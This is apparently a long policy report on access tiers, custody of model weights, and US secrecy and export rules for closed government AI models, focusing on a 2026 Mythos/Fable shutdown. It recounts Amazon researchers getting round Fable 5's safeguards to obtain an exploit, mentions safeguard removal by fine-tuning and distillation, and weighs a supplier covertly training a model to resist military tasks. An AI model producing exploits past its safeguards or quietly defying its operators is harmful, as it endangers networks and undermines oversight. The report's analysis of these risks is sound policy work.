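# Access controls and allied sharing for government AI models whose weights are never released

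## What a closed government model is and what access to it can mean

Some governments treat certain AI models as too sensitive to hand over. The models stay on guarded machines, and users send them requests and get answers back. Officials decide who can use a model, how much of it they can access, and whether foreigners and allied states are among the users. Most of the public evidence concerns the United States, and most of that concerns models that a company runs on its own machines for government-approved users.

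The guarded part of a closed government model is a file containing a long series of numbers, called weights. NTIA's *AI Model Weights* (NTIA is the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department) explains that an AI model uses these numbers to turn an input into an output, and that training on many examples sets their values. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the weights and the architecture, the plan by which a computer combines them, together make up the entire working model.

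Running a model, which engineers call inference, means loading its weights onto suitable processors and computing an answer to each new input. Anyone who has the weights and the processors can do this. A model can be closed, meaning that its owner never gives users the weights, because users can reach it over a network without having them. In hosted access, users send requests to machines that the owner or operator controls and receive only the answers.

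Once the weights are public, the owner cannot get them back. The French company Mistral released its model Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central operator to receive a takedown request. Anyone with a copy can run it on their own computer, where the developer cannot monitor its use, and can also change it. Adjusting a finished model takes far less skill, money and computing power than building one, and NTIA warns that hostile users can train away the safeguards and then share the altered model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the risks as then spreading "internationally and irreversibly".

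Closed models are easier to control than open ones, though the difference is not absolute. Very large models usually need data-centre hardware, which the law can still regulate after the weights leak. Users of closed models also find prompts that get round the safeguards, but the owner can block such a prompt the day it is discovered, which the publisher of an open model cannot do.

### Who holds the weights

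Custody means who physically and legally holds the weights, and so who can change the model or switch it off. People use "government model" for three different arrangements:

- A government builds the model itself. A defence ministry that trained one on its own classified archive would be an example, though public detail about such models is scarce.
- A government installs a company's model on its own network, as Los Alamos National Laboratory, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, has done with models from OpenAI.
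- A company keeps the model on its own machines and the government approves the users. In late June 2026 the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement for a list of named organisations to use Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

A government that builds its own model has full control over it. When a company's model is installed on government machines, the government controls the machines and can read the traffic, but the company decides whether there will be a next version and what it will be like. When the company hosts the model, it has all the practical control, and the government must use law, contract or persuasion to influence it. Conclusions about one arrangement therefore do not automatically apply to another. For example, the fact that a company can monitor its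 customers and cut them off is good evidence about hosted models but almost no evidence about a copy on a classified network that the company's staff cannot enter.

### From answers to a full copy

Researchers have long treated access as a matter of degree. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarizes Irene Solaiman's account of release as a gradient, from fully closed through staged release and hosted access to downloadable weights. It also summarizes Toby Shevlane's proposal for "structured access", in which a developer offers a model's abilities through an interface it controls, so it can enforce rules, monitor use and withdraw the service. Both researchers had in mind a developer choosing terms for its own product. For a government model, a state chooses the terms or imposes them on the developer, and it will usually want tiered access, in which users get different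 versions, functions or limits depending on their vetting and need.

The table lists five kinds of access, roughly in order of depth. The entries for the first three apply when the owner runs the service.

| Kind of access | What the user gains | What the owner can still see | What the owner can still limit or revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, through a monitored service | The model's abilities, minus what the safeguards block | Every request and answer | Everything, at once |
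| A version with fewer safeguards | Abilities that ordinary users do not get | Every request and answer | The user's access, and any safeguards left in place |
| Further training on the user's data | A model fitted to the user's language, records or trade | The training data and all later use | The adapted model, which stays on the owner's machines |
| An installed copy that the user runs but cannot extract | Privacy, and a service that needs no outside connection | Only what the user reports | New versions and support; the copy itself only by retrieving it or by a lock built in beforehand |
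| A full copy of the weights | Everything, including the power to alter the model and keep it | Nothing | Nothing by technical means |

The technical literature calls the first row black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) compares an auditor with black-box access to someone who can crash-test a car, and an auditor with the weights to someone who can also inspect every component. Black-box access is enough for most users, but it lets the model's owner learn from their questions. An intelligence service that sends its questions to a model in another country gives the owner something close to a list of what the service does not know. Access also depends on the goodwill of the owner and the owner's government. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic switched off two models for every customer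 after a US order against foreign users.

Access to a version with fewer safeguards is still black-box access, because the user sends requests and reads answers without seeing the model's internals. However, the model answers some requests it would otherwise refuse. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Mayer Brown, mentions finding unknown software flaws and writing working code to exploit them among the abilities that safeguards restrict. Network defenders want these abilities for much the same reason attackers do. An owner who grants them can monitor use as closely as before but gives up some of its power to refuse requests, so security depends much more on vetting users well.

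Further training, or fine-tuning, continues a model's training on a smaller body of material that the user supplies. The weights stay with the owner, but the model's behaviour is less secure. Users have removed the safeguards of closed models by fine-tuning the models through the developer's own interface, a method that NTIA lists alongside clever prompting. The user must also give the material to whoever holds the weights, so a state that will not show its archive to a foreign company cannot have this kind of access on that company's machines.

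The nearest concept for an installed copy is what *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) calls "de facto white-box" access, in which the user can run any process on the model indirectly but cannot copy its parameters. That paper is about outside auditors, so applying the idea to a ministry's server room is an extrapolation. Doing so also conflates where the machine is with what a given person may do on it, which a government would want to keep separate. An analyst using an installed model may well get only answers, with their own government doing the monitoring. The restriction on copying is also only as strong as the protections that enforce it, and a host that has the hardware in its own building for years has a far better chance of breaking them than a customer with a password.

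An ally that holds a full copy of the model can inspect its weights and inner workings, retrain it, and reproduce any of the shallower kinds of access on its own systems. But giving a copy to one allied government differs from publishing it. NTIA allows for weights that are shared with vetted researchers but not the public, and a single known recipient can sign an agreement and be held accountable for breaking it. However, the owner loses the means of checking whether the ally keeps the agreement. The copy is also only as safe as the ally's security, and if someone steals it, the owner is in the same position as if it had published the weights.

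Some access consists only of documents about the model, such as records of how the developer trained it and what the tests found. These may matter a great deal to an ally that must rely on a system it cannot inspect. Safety evaluators already treat such documents as part of access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) pairs black-, grey- and white-box access with minimal, substantial and comprehensive information about the model.

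### Secrecy rules and export rules

In the United States two bodies of rules bear on who is eligible, and their authors wrote neither with AI models in mind.

To see classified government information, a person needs a clearance, which is a government's finding that it can trust them up to a certain level, and a need to know, meaning that their work requires that particular item. Markings can also restrict access by nationality. Under ODNI's *Application of Dissemination Controls*, guidance from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, NOFORN (not releasable to foreign nationals) bars disclosure in any form to foreign governments, coalition partners and other foreign entities unless the agency that produced the information consents. REL TO permits release only to the countries listed after it, so an item that only the United States and Britain may see is marked REL TO USA, GBR.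 DISPLAY ONLY, which lets officials show information to named foreigners without leaving them a copy, is about the closest that rules made for documents come to hosted access.

Export rules, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers, protect technology whether or not it is secret. The Bureau's *Deemed Exports FAQs* count everyone without US citizenship as a foreign national, including tourists, students, diplomats and military personnel, except permanent residents (green card holders) and protected persons such as refugees. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States is a deemed export, which the law treats as a shipment to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. It needs a licence only if a real shipment to that country would need one. The Bureau's *Guidelines for Preparing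 Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024) require a separate application for each individual, with a passport, a résumé and a plan for keeping the technology away from unauthorised people. Lawyers dispute whether a hosted model's answer counts as a "release".

Suppose a British major with a high clearance takes up a post on an American base where the staff use an AI model. The U.S. Army's *Foreign Disclosure and Contacts with Foreign Representatives* (2015) limits exchange officers to the information allowed by a disclosure letter, which they may not read. It also bars them from using a computer unsupervised unless the information accessible on it is cleared for disclosure to their government. For an AI model, access would presumably depend on what information the model can retrieve. The major could use it if it drew only on files marked REL TO USA, GBR and the letter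 covered the work. If the model were also connected to even one NOFORN database, the major could not use it, at least not unsupervised.

The export rules treat the major as a foreign national regardless of clearance. If the model counts as controlled technology and shipping it to Britain would need a licence, then giving the major access also requires a licence or an applicable exception. An order like the one of June 2026, which covered foreign nationals everywhere, would have barred the major from the model even though the secrecy rules allowed access. The later letter on Mythos 5 exempted the listed organisations and "their foreign national employees", but it is unclear whether that wording would cover the major, since an officer on exchange still serves their own government.

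The two systems can also disagree in the opposite direction. If no licence is needed for Britain, the export rules allow the major access, but a NOFORN marking still forbids it. Similarly, the deemed-export rules do not apply to a British citizen with a green card, yet the Department of Defense's *Not Releasable to Foreign Nationals (NOFORN)* denies permanent residents access to NOFORN material, although it classes them as "U.S. Persons".

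Allied officers have met this problem in practice, because they can pass every test of trust that both governments apply and still be refused access over their nationality. Sean Corbett, a British air vice marshal, served at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, which says he was the first person without US citizenship to become a deputy director of a US intelligence agency. In *Beyond NOFORN*, Corbett and Danoy (2022) report that the Five Eyes states (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) accept one another's clearance standards, but that busy American analysts still mark material NOFORN (not releasable to foreign nationals) because it is the safe option. They want the marking lifted for Five Eyes officers posted inside US agencies, who would have the privileges and obligations of dual citizens during the posting. Everyone they interviewed favoured more sharing, so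 their brief is persuasive about how the rules work from the inside but weaker evidence on whether the caution is excessive.

### Three positions

Some would deny foreign nationals access to a closed government model, because access is hard to contain once it extends beyond a state's own citizens. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick did this in June 2026, citing the danger that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models, Reuters reported. Others would let vetted allies use a model through a controlled service while its weights stay where they are. Still others hold that allies need sovereign models, with weights, machines and operators under their own control, so that no foreign government can switch the models off.

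Much of the disagreement is about facts. The case for hosted access is strong if an owner can detect misuse and stop it. It weakens if users can regularly get round the safeguards (a "jailbreak"), or if they can train a rival model on the answers to copy the original's abilities without ever seeing the weights ("distillation"). Whether barring foreigners would help with either problem depends on how well nationality predicts who would attempt them. For an ally, the choice between borrowing a model and owning one depends on how likely it is to be cut off, how much weaker its own model would be, and whether it has work that cannot be done without the weights. A separate legal question is whether answering a foreign user's prompt counts as an export, which determines how far a US administration can control access under existing export laws.

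## How the United States holds closed models and grades access to them

The United States uses all three custody arrangements at once, sometimes within a single programme. Most public detail concerns the models that companies host, because the press reports on those companies' customers and their disputes with the government. For models inside classified networks, the public record consists of little more than company and laboratory announcements, a reporter's visit and some court filings.

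### Company models on government machines

Los Alamos National Laboratory's Venado supercomputer came into service in 2024 with 2,560 of Nvidia's Grace Hopper chips. In January 2025 the laboratory announced that it would install on Venado one of OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). It also planned to move the machine to a classified network and have it serve researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three laboratories responsible for American nuclear weapons. By the end of August, according to a later announcement from Los Alamos, Venado was on that network and running OpenAI's o3, and its new tasks included studies of how plutonium ages. Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer* (2026) reports that the move opened highly sensitive nuclear weapons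 research to the model.

In May 2025 an OpenAI representative with an armed escort carried the weights of o3 into the laboratory in locked metal briefcases, according to the Vox article that *Teun van der Weij's Shortform* quotes. So a copy of the model sits inside a government building, on a network that OpenAI presumably cannot reach from outside. If so, OpenAI cannot switch the model off or fix a fault remotely, and somebody with a clearance has to carry in every new version.

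Legal control of the copy is much less clear. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) names Microsoft as a partner in the deployment. It promises "careful and selective review of use cases" in the nuclear security work, and advice on safety from OpenAI researchers who hold clearances. It does not specify who owns the installed copy, whether OpenAI can ask for it back, or whether OpenAI's cleared staff can read what scientists type. The promised review could give OpenAI a veto over particular kinds of weapons work, or it could mean little more than joint planning. These terms matter more as the laboratory comes to rely on the model, which seems to have happened quickly. Gary Grider, a computing specialist at Los Alamos, told Vox, "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it."

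The number of people who can use the model is also uncertain. The Albuquerque Journal's *Los Alamos National Laboratory to use OpenAI’s models for national security research* put it at up to 15,000 scientists and credited OpenAI. But OpenAI said that the national laboratories host roughly 15,000 scientists. Venado serves only three of the seventeen laboratories, and a classified network admits only people with a clearance and a need for access, so the figure is best read as a loose upper limit.

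The Pentagon also has company models on classified networks. Anthropic announced in June 2025 that national security agencies were already using Claude Gov, a set of models it had built for them, and that only people who work in classified environments could use it. OpenAI agreed in February 2026 to supply models for the Pentagon's classified work. OpenAI said the models would run only in the cloud, under safeguards it controls, with cleared OpenAI staff involved. That would give the company a larger continuing role than it appears to have at Los Alamos. Who can change a model on a classified network therefore depends on who operates the machines and who approves updates, and the Pentagon and Anthropic have since disputed both in court.

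### Models built for the Energy Department

The main public example of a government building its own models is the Genesis Mission, a research programme that President Trump created by executive order in November 2025. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), requires the Energy Department to combine its supercomputers and the government's scientific data into one platform and use it to train large models for fields such as fusion, biotechnology and materials. Part of this work is secret. Scientific American reports that Genesis will use AI to search the department's archive of classified experiments and weapons tests.

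Custody within Genesis is mixed. Research teams get access to industry partners' models and the department's own tools, and many of the new models will come from universities and companies that build them with federal money and deliver them to the shared American Science Cloud. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists 278 projects with 342 participating institutions: 157 companies, 142 universities, 16 national laboratories, 13 nonprofit organisations and 14 others. GovCIO's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research* (2026) reports that all 342 get access to the shared cloud. The projects were selected for negotiation, which the department could still cancel, so the number of institutions that ended up with access may differ. Even so, a closed government programme with several hundred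 outside institutions on its platform allows much wider access than a locked room at Los Alamos.

The order deals with outsiders in general terms. The energy secretary must set "uniform and stringent" rules for collaborators who use the data, models and computers, and the rules must require compliance with classification, privacy and export-control law. The secretary must also set procedures for vetting users to "the highest standards" and write standard agreements for sharing models. The order has one sentence on other countries, which directs the president's science adviser to identify opportunities for international collaboration "to the extent appropriate".

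The department took some months to put this into practice. In March 2026, an expert group was still working out how to vet users, according to a Department of Energy presentation (2026). The department's April fact sheet, *Genesis Mission Infrastructure Team*, describes a platform with open, restricted and classified parts and with models secured at different classification levels. Tiered access is thus built into the platform, but the fact sheet does not explain which users or models belong at which level.

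The Department of Energy's contract templates for the unclassified projects, *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026), contain the fullest published rules. A foreign entity cannot take part as the main recipient or a subcontractor unless the department grants a waiver. Foreign entities include foreign governments, international organisations, and any company or university that is not organised to do business in the United States and has no place of business there. All work must take place in the United States unless the department agrees otherwise in writing.

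A French state laboratory would need a waiver to join a fusion project, regardless of France's relations with the United States. A French physicist employed by an American university would not, because the template excludes foreign entities and defines "foreign national" separately. If the physicist leads the project, the department will want to see their foreign connections and other sources of funding, and it can remove them from the work or limit their access to data. The university cannot appeal that decision. It is also responsible for export compliance, so the deemed-export rules apply to the physicist too. The template's strict ownership rules cover only "countries of concern", a list that begins with China, Russia, North Korea, Iran and Belarus. The American subsidiary of a French company could therefore apparently take part, while one under Chinese control could not.

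Governments can negotiate access despite these limits. In June 2026 Japan became the first international partner in Genesis, according to the Department of Energy's *United States and Japan Announce Historic $1 Billion Partnership* (2026). Each country plans to spend $500 million over five years, if its legislature provides the money. Eleven joint teams will link twelve American national laboratories with twelve Japanese institutions and will have access to the department's supercomputers and to Japan's Fugaku. Japanese scientists may be able to use models on the American supercomputers, but the announcement does not mention model weights or suggest that Japan can take copies of the models. Other allies could follow, since the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission Public-Private Partnerships Team* (2026) includes "international allies" among the partners that the programme wants to bring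 in. A rotating council of six people is to assess new partnerships on technical grounds.

The largest gap in the published rules is what happens to a model after training. In December 2025, Kara (2025) pointed out in *The Genesis Mission and the Future of AI-Enabled Research* that the order came with no public protocol for vetting suppliers and no conditions for classifying the resulting models. The July templates fill some of that gap. They define a project's "AI artifacts" to include weights, and they let the department review research at any time to decide whether it needs classification. A team that thinks it has produced something secret must submit it and restrict access for up to 30 days, or 90 if the information concerns the production or use of nuclear material or nuclear energy. The team must hand over the material if the department classifies it, but has no further duty to restrict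 access if the department does not answer in time.

That procedure makes sense for a document, which a reviewer can read from start to finish. Weights cannot be read this way, so the reviewer has to judge what the model might reveal in response to the right question, and the templates include no test for this. They also apply only to projects that the department expects to stay unclassified, so they do not cover the harder case of models that a laboratory trains on classified data. A university could build a model for open research, let its foreign staff use it for months, and then find that it had become secret under a standard that nobody outside the department has seen.

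### Company-hosted models and the June 2026 order

The government's role in approving users of company-hosted models developed in the summer of 2026. On 2 June President Trump signed *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an order that gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. Under the framework, a developer could ask whether a model under development counted as a "covered frontier model". If it did, the developer could give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which the two would choose together. An earlier draft reportedly asked for up to 90 days, but the White House withdrew it in May after the president worried that it would slow American companies in their competition with Chinese ones, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift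 Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026).

The 30 days come before the release to trusted partners, which may itself come well before any public release. In effect the order grades access by time, with the government seeing the model first, then a selected group, and everyone else later or never. The selected group could be quite broad, because the order tells the cybersecurity agency CISA to help state and local authorities and operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and community banks, get access to security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Access can also vary in depth within an institution. OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* promises selected cybersecurity researchers at the national laboratories wider access to its models' cyber capabilities, which their colleagues in other fields presumably will not get.

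Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House finished the framework by its deadline and then declined to publish it. Outsiders know its contents mainly from anonymous sources briefed on White House meetings of 4 August, who described it for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A month later, another Axios *Scoop* (2026) reported that the White House had not let people at an early-August meeting scan or photograph the final text, and that the companies involved were working more or less from memory. The table compares the sources' accounts with the text of the order.

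| Point | Text of the June order | The framework, according to Axios' sources |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified threshold of cyber ability; the NSA director decides | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks; no clear definition of either term |
| Government access | Up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners | A 30-day review, ideally of a model close to launch |
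| Reviewers | Several agencies design the process | Officials from various agencies; in September companies still did not know who would see their models |
| Handling during review | Protection for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property | High-security storage, detailed logs of who uses the model, and limits on employees' access |
| Trusted partners | Government and developers select them together | No published list; unclear whether foreign governments can qualify |

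The staff limits and access logs appear only in the right-hand column. The order contains neither, so both rest on anonymous accounts of a document that its readers could not copy. It is also unclear whose employees the limits cover. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes them to be the developer's own, which would mean that a company could not freely use its newest model while officials tested it. That would be a considerable concession from firms that rely on their own models for research. It would also address a real danger, because an unreleased OpenAI model was involved in break-ins at other organisations earlier in the year.

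The threshold is the other weak point. The NSA director applies a secret test to decide which models are covered, and Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm that advises technology companies, notes that developers have little means of contesting the result. Keeping the test secret is defensible, since a published list of the hacking tasks that worry the NSA would help attackers. The case for also hiding the definition of a covered model and the rules for choosing partners is weaker. One of Axios' sources said the definition amounted to the government telling companies they would know such a model when they made one. Allied governments outside the process have the same problem, as Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) observed, and cannot apply to become trusted partners under criteria they have never seen.

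Accounts differ on how voluntary the framework is. The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence for releasing a model. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously drawn up their own lists of organisations that receive their most capable cyber models, but in July CNBC reported that these lists would need government approval. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* relays that account, which came from two anonymous people, and a White House official's denial that the government approves releases. Both versions could be true in a narrow sense. A company may be free to ignore the framework, but few would do so after June, when the Commerce Department used export law to stop foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models and Anthropic needed weeks of negotiation to restore them.

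### When the supplier can withdraw or change the model

When Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 after the June export order, parts of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the US government's classified systems, also lost access. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* reported that some analysts were told on a Friday that their access would end. The agency's red teams, which attack its networks to find weaknesses, lost the model too, because their permission came through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme.

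Senator Mark Warner said the NSA's director had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. A US official later told The Economist's defence editor that Warner had misunderstood, and that the model had been part of an authorised test of internal networks. Even on the milder account, the agency lost a tool it was using to find holes in its own defences. The loss may have been partial, as one of Defense One's two anonymous sources thought the NSA could still use earlier versions under older arrangements.

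The episode shows that the government's legal authority over a model helps little when a company has custody of it. One department issued an order about foreigners, the company complied in the only way it thought workable, and an American intelligence agency lost its access as a side effect. A copy like the one on Venado would probably have kept running, because the company does not operate it and could not have shut it off. But such a copy becomes outdated, which matters a good deal in cybersecurity, where a model a few months old may miss flaws that a newer one finds.

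Some concerns about the supplier remain after a model is installed, and the Pentagon has gone to court over them. The dispute began when Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets it exclude a supplier from its contracts. In court the government argued that a company able to influence its model could disable it or change its behaviour, perhaps during a military operation, if the company decided that the military had violated one of its limits on use.

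Anthropic denies that it has any such power. Thiyagu Ramasamy, its head of public sector business, said in a March 2026 court filing that the company cannot alter Claude or shut it off once the military is running it. Ramasamy wrote that updates need approval from the government and its cloud provider, and that Anthropic cannot see what military users type. Anthropic also regards the designation as punishment for its public position on how the military should use AI.

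If Ramasamy is right, there is little basis for the fear that Anthropic could switch Claude off in the middle of an operation. Anthropic could still influence the model more slowly, because it trains each new version before delivery. A government that approves an update can test how the model behaves but cannot read from the weights everything it might do later. A supplier could in principle train a model to be reluctant to help with certain tasks, but only in rare circumstances. Any company that trains a model for the Pentagon could do this, including those that accept its terms, so it is a rather weak reason for excluding Anthropic alone. Anthropic differed from the others in announcing its limits in advance, and a supplier that had the same reservations but was less open about them would be at least as dangerous.

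The courts have so far disagreed. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other designation two to one, with the majority accepting that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, The Next Web reported. The September ruling still stood in mid-November, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

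## The case for keeping foreign nationals out

The Commerce Department's order to Anthropic of 12 June 2026 was about the people who use a model, whereas the Pentagon worried about a supplier that might tamper with its own model. The order was the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to one of the most capable AI models, according to HSF Kramer (2026). It lasted eighteen days, and most of what outsiders know about how such a ban works in practice comes from that period.

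Keeping the weights on guarded machines does not help much if the model's answers are themselves dangerous. A person with an account on Mythos 5 could ask it to find undiscovered flaws in a program and write code that exploits them, and would still have the code after Anthropic closed the account. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, and therefore "uniquely attractive to malicious actors". An intelligence service may need only one working exploit to get into a power company's network.

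A foreign intelligence service can get access without applying in its own name by opening an account through a front company, recruiting an employee of an approved customer or buying a stolen password. Anthropic already blocked users in China, but a block by location stops only people who connect from there. If the Commerce Department had barred only Chinese and Russian citizens, a Chinese agency could have worked through someone with a different passport. This is the best reason for making the ban worldwide, though Lutnick did not state it. His letter to Anthropic named the risk from foreign military intelligence, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), but Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reported that he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary.

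Another argument concerns speed. Officials who learn that the public version of such a model may have a hole in its safeguards can investigate while it stays online, or take it down first. If they take it down and the alarm is false, customers lose a few weeks' use of a product they had only just received. If they leave it up and the alarm is real, hostile users have more time to collect exploits that no later order can take back. The government also had its own networks to repair. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an administration official said that anything at Mythos's level or above would have to go through the administration so that it could harden its own security first. This reasoning is sound, but it supports taking the model away from everyone, because an American criminal with a working exploit is dangerous too.

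### From launch to shutdown and back

Anthropic released its first Mythos model in April 2026 to 12 American technology and financial firms, and then to about 40 more software companies, so that they could fix flaws in their software before attackers found them. Foreign governments and companies also wanted the model. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 further organisations, many of them overseas, and that the administration approved the list. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. *U.S. Blocks Foreign Access to Mythos* (Asia Business Daily) reports that Anthropic took several days to name them, and that the administration began to review export controls during the delay. The NSA was pressing for emergency controls before the next models came out.

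Those models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, came out on Tuesday 9 June. They share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners in Project Glasswing. (Anthropic's own dates are the safest guide to these events. HSF Kramer places Mythos 5 in April, and Mayer Brown puts one week between two letters that came two weeks apart.)

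Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, found a way round Fable 5's safeguards within two days. Its researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on Thursday 11 June, and at least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning.

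Accounts of the next day differ. NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, summarising Politico's reporting, says senior officials spent around 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the company got a call at 1 p.m. on Friday giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said in a post that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Anthropic maintained that the bypass was minor and that the government had approved the launch. An administration official countered, in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), that the company knew someone could get round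 the safeguards and released the model anyway.

At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Lutnick that required it to get a licence before providing either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", under threat of criminal and civil penalties. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone.

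The worldwide shutdown may have been deliberate, though it looks like an accident of clumsy drafting. A US official told Axios (*How the world's top AI models were revived*, 2026) that Amodei called Lutnick back that night after realising that the models would have to go offline, and that Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If the official's account is right, the department wanted a recall and used a rule about foreigners to get one. In that case, the episode is poor evidence about excluding foreign nationals, because for the first two weeks nobody tried to give Americans access while keeping others out.

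Anthropic sent engineers to Washington to argue that it had already dealt with the problem. The NSA and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models, told the company that its changes were not good enough, and it made more. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners and lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for the organisations listed in Annex A. *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026) reports that the list covered more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. The group was narrower than the 111 organisations the administration had approved earlier, many of which were foreign. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and the ban on Fable 5 stayed in place.

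Four days later, on 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models in a letter to Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder, and Anthropic brought Fable 5 back worldwide on 1 July. According to Baran (2026), in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the letter relied on Anthropic's promises to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models. The department can reimpose the requirement if Anthropic breaks these promises or if "circumstances change", a condition that gives it wide discretion.

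### How firm the evidence is

The Amazon report is the best-established item, because Anthropic does not deny that Amazon's bypass worked, but its importance is disputed. Katie Moussouris, head of Luta Security, read the report and told Axios that the government's response was far out of line with its contents, because the researchers had asked the sort of questions that defenders ordinarily ask. The report also had no particular connection with foreigners, since an American user could get past the safeguard as easily as anyone else.

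The most alarming claim came from Senator Warner, who said at a Senate hearing on 11 June, the day before the order, that Mythos had broken into almost all of the classified systems within hours. He was repeating what the NSA's director had told him. The Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026) later reported a more limited version from an anonymous official, in which the model identified flaws within hours during the test but did not necessarily exploit them in that time. Even this version strongly supports the claim that the model was dangerous in skilled hands, but it is not evidence that a foreign service had access to it.

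Outsiders seem to have gained access to the restricted Mythos model in April, using information from a data breach, according to Tom's Hardware. Security Management's *Distillation AI Systems* notes that Anthropic announced an investigation into such claims at the time. This is the best public support for the argument about ordinary accounts, since Anthropic had admitted only a few dozen firms and access leaked within weeks. But a rule based on nationality would not stop someone who logs in with stolen details, because they would look like an authorised user who had passed the check.

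Two further pieces of evidence concern China, and both are weak. The first involves SK Telecom, South Korea's largest mobile operator and one of the organisations Anthropic added to Glasswing. The administration suspected it of ties to China and asked Anthropic to cut it off, which Anthropic quickly did. Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier* dates this to days before the order. SK Telecom said there was no basis for linking it with China, and none of the reports describes the suspected ties or any misuse of the model. Officials had good reason to be annoyed that Anthropic had added organisations before telling them, but a company can avoid this problem by submitting names in advance.

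The other item is the claim that a group linked to China had already used Mythos. It comes from one unnamed person quoted by Albergotti (2026) in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. Albergotti could not establish which group it was, how it gained access or how the White House found out. Anthropic said that officials never raised the matter in their talks about the order. By 26 June, the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026) presented the claim as the reason for the restrictions, without these caveats.

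The government may have better evidence that it cannot publish. On 18 June, four members of Congress from both parties asked for it in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). They requested the factual basis for the military intelligence risk, including which tests supported it and who ran them, and offered to meet behind closed doors. Mayer Brown is more sympathetic to the department and considers that the risk has a basis in the public record, given the models' reported abilities. Those abilities establish that a hostile intelligence service would want the model. There is much weaker public evidence that one could get it, or that barring all foreign nationals would prevent this.

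### Who could use Mythos 5 after each letter

Suppose an American bank had access to Mythos 5 through Glasswing when the order arrived and was later listed in Annex A. Two of its security analysts, a US citizen and a Canadian on a work visa, sit side by side in New York. The other two people in this example are a Canadian government official in Ottawa and an engineer at Anthropic's San Francisco office who has neither US citizenship nor a green card.

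| Person | After the letter of 12 June | After the letter of 26 June | After the letter of 30 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen at the bank | Legally yes, but Anthropic had switched the model off | Yes | Yes |
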